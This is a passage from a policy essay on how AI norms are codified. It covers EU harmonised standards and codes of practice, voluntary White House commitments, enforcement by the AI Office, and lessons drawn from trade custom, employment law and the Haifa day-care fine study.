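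The Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain confidential. On this reading, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October, but not the record of the discussions behind it. The Commission has a textual argument, since an uncited draft gives nobody a presumption of conformity. But the public gains the right to read a standard just after the best opportunity to change it has passed.

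People who want to influence a standard have to rely on the public enquiry, and even reading the draft for it can cost money. DIN (2026) offered the German edition of the EN 18286 draft from €149.80, while the Greek standards body had the draft on its website. That price is trivial for a large software company but might matter to a group that advises rejected job applicants. By contrast, anyone can read a legislature's bills and amendments for free, and the same is true of the IETF's robots.txt standard, RFC 9309, and its earlier drafts.

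The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It nevertheless encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for more openness. These are suggestions, and both bodies are private organisations that set their own rules.

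### How quickly a standard can change

The first AI standard took about as long as the law it supports, although speed is supposed to be the main advantage of standards over legislation. The AI Act took about three years and three months from the Commission's proposal to publication. The standard, EN 18286, took about three years and two months from the first request to publication, and JTC 21 had already existed for two years when the request arrived.

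The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because legislators were still changing the Act during the committee's first year of work on the request, and the Commission didn't issue a version of the request matching the final text until 2025. Consensus among national bodies also takes longer than a majority vote. But when legislators were in a hurry, they amended the Act in about eight months, from the Omnibus proposal in November 2025 to the final text in July 2026.

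Revising a standard should be easier than writing the first one. CEN and CENELEC have promised to start on the next version of each fast-tracked standard as soon as they publish it, and they don't need Parliament's agreement. But the legal presumption covers only the version cited in the Official Journal, so a revised text needs another review and citation before companies can rely on it.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform the whole system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and specify when common specifications can fill a gap. The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies. This might bring in practitioner norms sooner, because industry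 groups often write down a practice long before JTC 21 could. Four years is still slow for AI, since a committee that started work when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would only be finishing about now.

### Who decides how much unfairness is acceptable

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the real rule-making under the Act would probably happen in standardisation, where private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would make choices that affect those rights. Writing a standard for the strength of a ladder is mostly an engineering problem, but a standard for software that judges people also has to address how the software may treat them.

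Suppose the recruitment software recommends 30% of men and 24% of women for interview. One engineer might want to equalise these rates. Another might want the software to be equally good at recognising qualified men and qualified women, which can produce unequal recommendation rates if the two groups differ. In general the software cannot do both, and no test can show which engineer is right, because they disagree about what fairness means.

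If JTC 21 chooses one measure and sets a limit, a committee whose members' employers are secret will have made a political decision for the whole EU. If it only tells providers to choose a suitable measure and document the choice, the recruitment company decides how much inequality to accept and can then claim the presumption of conformity. The Commission's checklist favors the first option because it calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

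Defenders of the system point out that elected bodies keep control before and after a standard is written. The Commission writes the request and reviews the result, Parliament and the member states can object, and the Commission can replace a standard that neglects fundamental rights. They could add that legislators caused the difficulty. The Act requires providers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level but doesn't define "acceptable", so companies would define it if a committee did not.

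These safeguards work best when a standard contradicts the Act. They help much less when the Act leaves a question open, because the reviewers have nothing to compare the committee's answer with. The Commission has said that it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets its legal conditions. A numerical limit on unequal treatment would look like technical content.

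In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose avoiding this problem by having standards prescribe minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, while leaving the ethical decision to the people closest to each use. The recruitment company would have to publish both the interview rates and the error rates for men and women. An employer and its staff representatives could then decide whether to accept them. JTC 21 is better qualified to specify these measurements than to decide how much inequality is too much. But the proposal depends on employers and staff reading the figures and being free to reject the software, and the American experience with model cards in hospitals suggests that neither is guaranteed.

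## Do voluntary commitments and codes of practice preserve norms better than law?

Companies can sign voluntary commitments quickly, whereas a harmonised standard takes years to write. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included sharing information about risks, testing their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), and protecting model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

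A voluntary pledge can outlast a government, and it lets each company decide how to keep a norm. The worry is that nobody has to check whether the company keeps it.

### What became of the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's wording, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had kept that part of the promise. Two researchers scored every question separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

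The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. That average includes companies that received points because they made no audio or image models, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other promise. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for recording where media came from. For this promise, the companies already had a shared practice that their competitors followed.

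The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17%, but its results table gives 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the table. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Half of the 16 also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

These scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to disclose how, so a zero does not prove that it broke its promise. The vague wording also made some points easy to earn. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its messaging services prevents it from detecting some abuse.

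We also can't tell from the scores whether the pledge changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. If so, the pledge mostly recorded what its first signatories were already doing and had less effect on the rest.

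Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable. The Seoul pledge on safety frameworks came closer to this because it named a document and a deadline. Only twelve developers seem to have had a framework by then, so at least eight of the twenty signatories that CSIS counted probably missed the deadline. Outsiders could see this more easily than they could check compliance with the White House pledge. But the deadline did not stop companies from loosening their frameworks later.

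### Codes with a law behind them

The EU's codes of practice are also voluntary, but they describe how companies can meet binding duties. The idea appears to date from November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy wanted the makers of general-purpose models to regulate themselves through codes instead of facing rules the three countries considered untested. The negotiators kept the binding rules and added the codes as a way to comply with them.

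The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to draft the 2025 code for general-purpose models, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. The experts published three drafts and took comments on each. Companies that develop models also met the experts in separate workshops, while most other participants relied on written comments and a few large online meetings. For the 2026 code on AI-generated content, six experts consulted more than 187 participants in three rounds, according to the European Commission.

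Standards committees need consensus, whereas the experts who drafted the general-purpose code could adopt a rule that most participants opposed. This helps explain why they were so much faster. The code was ten weeks late, but it took about a year from the call for participants to the final text, compared with more than three years for the first AI standard.

A finished code has legal value only if it passes an adequacy assessment, which determines whether a company that follows the code would meet its duties under the Act. The amending regulation of July 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) removed from the article on codes the Commission's power to give a code general validity. It also put the Commission in charge of the assessment, though the Commission must take "utmost account" of the member states' opinion.

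When a company signs the code, the European Commission focuses on whether the company follows it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign breaks no law, but it must show that it complies in some other way. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's own measures with those in the code, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

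Even a company that rejects the code has to explain itself by reference to it. The Commission made refusing more burdensome than signing, but the US administration's accusation that it forced American companies to sign goes too far, because some declined and kept selling in Europe.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported that the first list of signatories to the general-purpose code had 26 names. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21, not counting xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The Commission gives no reason for the difference. Signatories can leave at any time, but the Commission warns that new names may take time to appear. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

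Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a statement reproduced by Mondaq, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". A year later Meta signed the code on AI-generated content. According to PPC Land (2026), the two decisions are consistent because the second code applies to how a model's output is marked, not to the model itself.

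| Company | General-purpose models, 2025 | AI-generated content, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Whole code | Signed |
| Amazon | Whole code | Not on the list |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Not on the list |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |

The content code passed its assessment in July 2026, with the Commission's opinion on the 8th and the member states' on the 9th (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*). By the end of that month, about 190 organisations had signed, about half of them small or recent companies, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories include Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania.

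Most of the news outlets that signed the code are from Lithuania and Greece. Few of Europe's best-known newspapers signed, even though the experts had relaxed the code's demands on newsrooms after journalists' unions objected. This may be because an outlet can claim the exemption for reviewed text without signing.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission could not fine a developer of general-purpose models before 2 August 2026. In July, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) argued that the AI Office's first choices would decide whether companies treated the code of practice as a serious framework or a "voluntary gesture".

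The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the companies that build these models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. The Act does not mention the three chapters. The experts divided the subject that way, and officials now organise their questions around it, even for companies that never signed.

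*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November, although both had signed the whole code of practice. The European Commission (2026) still says it prefers to start with informal technical talks with companies. Those talks may well improve safety, but the public cannot see what the companies promise in them.

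### What happened when a voluntary code hardened

The EU has turned more than one voluntary code for online platforms into something closer to law. Platforms backed this change for a code on online hate, Agence Europe reported, but were warier of it for one on disinformation. They and advertisers had signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and a stronger version in 2022. It listed 132 measures, such as working with fact-checkers and opening data to researchers, and each signatory chose which to adopt.

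In February 2025 the European Commission and the member states' board agreed that, from 1 July, the disinformation code would have the status of a code of conduct under the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). Signatories now face an independent audit every year, and the Commission uses the code as a benchmark when it judges whether the largest platforms do enough about the risks they create (Digital Watch, *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, 2026).

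In January 2025, just before the decision, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok revised which of the code's measures they would follow. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the old and new lists. On average, each service had adopted 77 measures in 2022 and kept 53, a cut of 31%. The services dropped 64% of their measures on fact-checking, 55% of those on political advertising and 52% of those on helping researchers. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, went from 99 measures to 47, and TikTok from 114 to 72. Facebook made a smaller cut, from 112 to 96. X had left the code in 2023.

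The timing suggests that the platforms cut back because the code would soon be more strictly enforced, and one of their explanations supports this. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures to help users, and audits came only with the code's new status. It also argued that its risks did not justify working with fact-checkers, although its own risk assessment rated election misinformation as a high risk.

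The cuts had other causes too. Mark Zuckerberg had announced in early January that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States, and platforms had political reasons to move the same way. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising, saying they no longer accept political ads. That is a fair reason for some of the cuts, but Democracy Reporting International replies that a ban still needs monitoring, and that political actors got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections.

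It is harder to tell how much practice disappeared along with the promises. *But did they really?* examined the reports that platforms published in early 2023 and found only partial compliance, with data that were often missing or unreliable. European fact-checkers complained in EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years and were now formally abandoning them. If so, some of the 77 measures existed only on paper, and the new code mainly made an existing failure visible.

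An audit can still protect the 53 measures that remain, but not the others, much as an auditor in Illinois cannot hold a company to a promise it removed the year before. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group, also argues that nobody defined success for the code. Platforms report how many posts they labelled or deleted, but these counts do not show whether people who spread falsehoods lost reach or money.

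The code on AI-generated content avoids one of these weaknesses. A company can sign the section for developers, the section for users of AI, or both, but it cannot pick individual commitments, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A signatory that dislikes one measure must accept it or leave, and other companies will notice if it leaves. The general-purpose code is looser, as xAI's partial signature shows.

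### A voluntary framework as a legal defence

American states have found another use for a voluntary text, the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in 2023 to help organisations identify, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Companies that signed the White House pledge promised to join a forum for sharing good practice, and the pledge cited the framework as an example.

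The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, in force since 1 January 2026, gives companies a reason to follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The act prohibits a short list of deliberate misuses, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the guidance or framework.

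Colorado had offered a similar defence in its AI Act of 2024, which aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets jobs, loans and the like. A company could use the defence if it found and corrected its own violation and complied with either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission rejected for the EU's purposes. But Colorado's legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, so the duty that the defence covered did not apply for two years after the act passed.

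A defence of this kind keeps the text voluntary while rewarding those who use it, and it lets NIST update the guidance without waiting for legislators. Texas refers to the most recent version, so its law changes whenever NIST revises the text, whether the revision reflects better engineering or the politics of whoever runs the agency. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the framework.

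The reward is also modest, because a company needs the defence only after it has broken the law, and the Texas law covers few acts that a careful company would commit. The framework may matter more in ordinary negligence cases, as evidence of reasonable care.

### When "voluntary" works like a licence

A voluntary scheme can also be stricter than it looks. Early government access to new models began as an arrangement between a few companies and officials. Wang and colleagues found that, at the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

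In June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

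The argument is persuasive because developers have just watched the government take a rival's models off the market for nearly three weeks. The order does not stop a developer from skipping early access and releasing its model, but the developer cannot be sure that officials would leave an untested model alone. Most companies in that position would volunteer for early access.

A real licensing law would at least specify what the government was testing for, how long testing could take and how a developer could appeal. Under the voluntary scheme, companies have no such guarantees and the public cannot judge whether the tests are any good. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The norm of early testing has probably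 spread further than it would have through pledges alone, but it now depends on how one administration uses a power that Congress did not design for this purpose.

### What flexibility is worth

Companies sometimes promise more than the law requires. WhatsApp and Messenger agreed under the disinformation code to limit how widely users can forward messages, although the Digital Services Act does not, in principle, cover private messaging. The code's reports were also the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied to the platforms for data and how many the platforms had refused.

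A voluntary text can also keep provisions that legislators have to trade away. The EU's general-purpose code still calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions, while only Illinois kept it among the three American states. One likely reason is that a company that dislikes a code can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, so it has less need to fight every clause.

A norm has less reach in a voluntary commitment or code than in law. Meta and xAI do not have to follow the parts of the general-purpose AI code that they rejected, and any signatory can leave. A company that abandons its White House commitments risks some bad press, while one that leaves an AI Act code still has the legal duty and must persuade officials that its own method meets it.

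That second arrangement protects a norm better than a bare pledge, provided officials are willing to reject a poor substitute. The first test will probably come under the disinformation code. A platform that drops a measure must be able to show that the replacement works at least as well, and Meta has said that it may reconsider fact-checking in Europe. If it replaces fact-checkers with notes written by users, the Commission will have to decide whether the notes work as well.

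## What does a norm lose, and gain, when it becomes law?

Before the Commission can decide whether users' notes can replace fact-checkers, it will have to work out what made fact-checking useful. American lawyers, sociologists and economists faced versions of this problem long before AI, when courts or officials began to enforce what people had done by custom. Some concluded that enforcement damages a custom. But custom alone often does little for people outside the group that follows it.

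### Grain merchants and the Commercial Code

Karl Llewellyn, the principal drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, wanted judges to settle business disputes by the way merchants actually trade. The Code is a model law on sales and other commercial dealings that American states have enacted. Under it, an agreement includes more than the written words, so judges also look at what is usual in the trade and how the parties have behaved under earlier contracts and the current one.

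The case for having courts read trade norms into contracts is that merchants leave out whatever they both take for granted, so a judge who reads only the written terms may enforce a bargain that neither of them made. *Llewellyn's Heirs*, an article on his influence, credits Llewellyn with understanding that commercial law must be shaped by the world it operates in. Others involved in drafting the Uniform Commercial Code wanted something different. *Downtown Code* (2001), a history of the Code's early years, describes a conflict between a system in which courts use commercial norms to supervise trade and one in which autonomous businesses make contracts that nobody regulates.

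*Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996), by the law professor Lisa Bernstein, tested Llewellyn's idea on merchants who had their own court. The National Grain and Feed Association has arbitrated disputes between its members since 1896, and anyone who joins must agree to arbitration. The arbitrators come from the industry, so they should recognise its customs more easily than a judge would. Yet they do not let custom or past behaviour change a written term, whereas courts applying the Code often do.

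Bernstein explains this by separating the norms merchants follow while they want to keep trading with each other from the norms they want a third party to apply once the relationship has broken down. Suppose a feed mill's contract says that corn must arrive by Friday, but the mill accepts frequent Monday deliveries because it wants to keep a good supplier. Then the two fall out, and the mill demands damages for the latest delay. The association's arbitrators would hold the supplier to Friday, but a court applying the Code might conclude from the mill's past patience that Monday was acceptable.

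After a ruling like that, the mill has a reason to complain about the first late truck. Bernstein argues that the Code therefore makes merchants less willing to be flexible, although its drafters meant to promote flexibility. They wanted the law to reflect commercial reality and did not see that enforcing the norms would change that reality.

Norms can still be worth writing down. The association's trade rules are supposed to "reflect trade practice", and they cover everything from forming a contract to paying damages. But the merchants chose which practices to make enforceable and left the rest to goodwill. They can also contract out of the trade rules.

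Defenders of the Code reply that custom matters widely in commerce, and that Bernstein has at most identified conditions in which courts do better to ignore it (Gillette 2004). That seems a fair reading of her evidence. Grain merchants deal with one another repeatedly, and their association can name, suspend or expel a member who defies an award. An AI company and a person harmed by its model usually have no such relationship to protect.

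Her argument fits AI companies better when they deal with regulators. Anthropic, like the grain merchants, now puts some promises in a document meant for enforcement and others in a voluntary policy. Some platforms dropped commitments under the disinformation code just before audits began, much as a mill might stop accepting late trucks, though some of these platforms probably wanted to drop the commitments anyway.

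### Personnel departments and the judges who trusted them

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but did not tell employers how to organise themselves to prevent it. Companies set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, and these spread until most large employers were expected to have them. The sociologist Edelman argues in *Working law* (2016) that this happened because a broad and ambiguous law leaves managers to decide what it means in daily practice.

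Judges then began to accept the managers' answer. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. The researchers recorded whether a judge mentioned such a procedure, treated it as relevant, and deferred to it. Deferring meant inferring from the procedure, without asking whether it worked, that the employer had not discriminated. Judges deferred more and more often over the period.

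If a woman sues after losing a promotion to a less experienced man, her employer may show the court a grievance procedure and a file of evaluations. A deferential judge takes these as signs of a fair company and never asks whether anyone has won a grievance. Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the judge had to decide something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's intentions.

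*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same cases to test whether deference affected the result. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The difference was greatest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise sided with employees more often, so hostility to employees is unlikely to explain it. But judges write their opinions after deciding, so some may have ruled for the employer on other evidence and cited the procedure as an extra reason. Some procedures may also have prevented discrimination.

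Krieger and colleagues accept that some measures work. They cite a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, which found that agreements with goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased the number of both groups in management, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. The agreements committed employers to a result that outsiders could count.

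American judges came to make this inference without any statute telling them to. The EU's AI Act writes a similar inference into law through the presumption of conformity. The Commission does review each standard first, which no one did for the grievance procedures. But a quality management standard such as EN 18286 carries much the same risk that the procedure will be accepted in place of the result.

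### A fine for late parents

Personnel departments show how companies can change a law, and a study of Israeli day-care centres suggests that a penalty can change the people who pay it. Parents at ten private centres in Haifa were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. When they were late, a teacher had to wait, and the parents paid nothing.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, first spent four weeks counting how many parents came late to collect their children from ten day-care centres. At the start of the fifth week, they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and kept the other four for comparison. Parents who were ten or more minutes late owed 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. In the seventeenth week the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another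 four weeks.

Lateness rose at the six centres that introduced a fine. They averaged 8 late arrivals a week each before the fine, about 16 during it, and almost 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The four centres without a fine went from 10 to about 8 over the same months.

The well-known explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a purchase. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. Once the extra time had a price, they could buy it without guilt, and they still treated it as a service after the fine was removed.

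Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a sense of obligation. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not be sure that a centre wouldn't eventually expel their child. The fine showed parents that nothing worse was likely to happen, and they still knew this after it was cancelled. Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

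Another of their experiments somewhat supports the idea that naming a price changes how people see a task. They paid participants 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Participants who were also promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

Living Economics, a teaching website, objects that the day-care fine was bound to work like a price. The fine was the same no matter how late parents were or how often. It appeared on the monthly bill beside the ordinary fee, and other parents seldom learned who had paid it, so nobody felt ashamed. Ten shekels was also roughly the market rate, since a babysitter earned that much in 30 to 40 minutes and parents rarely came after half past four. By comparison, the Israeli fine for leaving a dog's droppings on the street was 360 shekels.

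Gneezy and Rustichini themselves accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They add that many American centres charge fees that grow with the delay and seem, from casual observation, to have few late parents. *Is a Fine Still a Price*, a later replication project, counts more than 2,000 citations of the original study, though it covered only ten centres in one part of one city.

The study is still a useful warning about small, fixed penalties. Under California's SB 53, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU's maximum rises with a company's revenue, which makes the penalty harder to treat as a fee. Neither penalty includes the damage to a company's reputation, which the Haifa parents hardly had to consider.

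### What people outside the trade gain

The grain association's heaviest penalty is expulsion, which doesn't affect a trader who never joined. AI companies' norms have the same weakness. OpenAI could release GPT-4.1 without a model card because it was willing to put up with the criticism. A law can bind companies that never adopted the norm. California's, for example, requires xAI to publish a safety framework, as its rivals do.

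Law can also protect companies that follow a norm from losing business to those that don't. The sales experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that a company that labels its chatbot while its competitors don't will lose customers, however sincerely its managers believe in disclosure. This is the best argument against leaving norms uncodified.

People outside the trade can also gain a remedy. In the tug case, the coal on the two sunken barges belonged to companies that had no say in the tugs' equipment. The Second Circuit upheld a decree that made the tugs and the barges jointly liable to those companies. The tugs had to pay only half of the barge owner's loss because both barges had leaked and their pumps had failed.

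Judge Hand refused to let custom excuse the towing company, because a trade "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages". He relied on evidence as well as his own opinion. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and the tows that took shelter had shown what careful masters did with a forecast before anyone knew there would be a lawsuit. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter too if he had heard the evening report.

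Later courts have used this power carefully, but not always predictably. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Boston said that courts need a good reason to find that a whole boat-building trade has lagged. In 1974 Washington State's highest court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. A trade may therefore not learn what the law required until it has lost a case.

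Hand and the judges in Edelman's sample reached opposite results partly because they had different evidence. A court can find out whether a radio worked and what other captains did that night, but it cannot see why a manager passed someone over for promotion, so it relies on the company's paperwork. Among the AI norms, compliance with robots.txt is easier to check than an editor's review of an AI-written article, because server logs show whether a crawler ignored robots.txt, while a reader sees only the finished text.

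The last gain is that nobody can drop a legal duty quietly. Zhu found that companies left many changes to their safety frameworks out of their own accounts of what had changed. ONC could not repeal the model card rule without publishing its reasons, which gave opponents such as California's attorney general something to answer and gave hospitals time to prepare. But a repeal removes the duty for every vendor at once, whereas companies abandon a voluntary norm one at a time.

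### Whether law helps the people who do the work

People who test and document AI systems inside companies often want regulation because it helps them get a budget. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025, and more than 120 of them report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff respond by telling their managers that the work is a condition of selling in regulated markets. This argument works best in firms that already have strong legal and compliance departments.

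The review also suggests that law affects which values practitioners notice. Privacy, the field with the most established law, came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. Many European practitioners said they knew about these issues from the EU's data protection regulation. Practices have also become more regular. Before 2022, companies often had no process for documenting ethical risks, but some now count good documentation toward an employee's performance targets.

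Legal pressure does not guarantee that anyone does the work well. Studies of finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it. Practitioners elsewhere feared that their reviews were turning into "check-the-box" exercises, and blamed a lack of time and staff. If they are right, much of the paperwork comes from laws that demand a document without making sure anyone has time to think about it. The review therefore recommends that regulators support training, dedicated roles and ways to escalate concerns, and require companies to show how they acted on the risks they found.

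Most of the studies behind these findings rely on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what practitioners believe about regulation than of what it caused. Most participants were in the United States or Europe, and few of the studies looked at generative AI. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, one of the regulated companies.

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with those who do. One expert, whom officials had invited to test a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms from government agencies and monitoring firms and had to check whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four colleagues divided up a similar list and discussed only the words on it.

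Red teaming is supposed to find harms that nobody has thought of, which a list of known harms cannot include. China's lists also reflect what the state wants to keep off the internet, so they are better evidence of how a detailed rule can narrow a practice than of how a safety law would work elsewhere.

An engineer at an online shopping company said it aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators go after the worst offender and being the safest would spoil the customers' experience. The company was weighing the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rules, as a parent might weigh a daycare's late fee against the convenience of a late pickup. Its strategy depends on regulators targeting the worst offender, and random inspections would remove most of the advantage of being second worst.

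The law weakened these tests, but so did commercial pressures that would remain without any regulation. One red teamer recalled a boss who hinted, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the defending team ought to win because it would save trouble later. Most of the teams started work only after the product was built, when a serious finding meant expensive changes. Some teams still went beyond a checklist, including one that arranged a human counsellor for users who showed distress while testing a therapy chatbot.

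### Six possible losses

The cases of the grain merchants, the personnel departments, the late parents and the red teamers suggest six things that a norm can lose when it becomes law. Readers can check for each loss by comparing the legal text with what people did before.

| Possible loss | Question to ask | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which conduct did the norm cover that the law leaves out? | Wikipedia expects a bot to be useful and its operator to repair damage; California's 2018 law covers only certain deceptive bots |
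| Context | What setting or relationship made the norm work? | Robots.txt managed traffic on web servers before the EU used it for copyright |
| Intended reader | Whom was the practice meant to inform? | Researchers wanted model cards to reach the people a model affects; the EU sends most documentation on high-risk systems to authorities |
| Ambition | Did people aim higher than the law now asks? | Microsoft moved from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its safety framework, citing regulatory obligations |
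| Authorship | Who could write, interpret and change the norm? | Wikipedia's editors write their own bot rules; a committee whose members' employers are not public drafts the EU's AI standards |
| Motive | Why did people follow it? | Testers who once looked for any harm check a list of words |

A law can also make a norm harder to revise, which matters most when the technology is changing quickly.

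The evidence is stronger for some of the six than for others. Anyone can check the losses of scope and intended reader by comparing the legal texts with the older practice. The effect on motive is the hardest to establish, because the day-care study has a rival explanation and the red teamers' accounts do not describe how the same people worked before they had a list.

Whether a loss is regrettable depends on who suffers it. After 1932 towing companies could no longer decide whether a radio was necessary, and the people whose coal they towed were safer as a result. Editors who lose control over what counts as a proper review may have more reason to object, because a government that defines good editing can use that definition against newspapers it dislikes.

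A law also has to be compared with what developers did before it. Most model cards on Hugging Face left out the model's limitations before any law required a card. A statute that accepts cards that omit them falls short of what Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, but it does not end a practice that most developers followed.

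## Does codification fix AI norms before the risks are understood?

Legislators who write a norm into law early may protect people against the wrong danger. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can steer it fairly easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised on untarred roads.

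A law based on that advice would have dealt with dust and ignored exhaust fumes. But a government that waited until it understood traffic would have found whole cities designed around the car. Collingridge did not think better prediction could solve this, so he advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct. If he was right, the date of an AI law matters less than how easily legislators can change it as they learn more.

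### Precise rules and open-ended duties

Drivers know what a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour requires, and the police can enforce it with a camera, but the limit is the same in thick fog as on a clear morning. A duty to drive at a safe speed allows for the weather, though a driver may not learn what was safe until a court decides. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. Standards in this sense are different from the technical standards that CEN and CENELEC publish.

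The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the main difference between a rule and a standard is whether the law's requirements are worked out before people act or afterwards. Rules make more sense when many people do much the same thing, as drivers do, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

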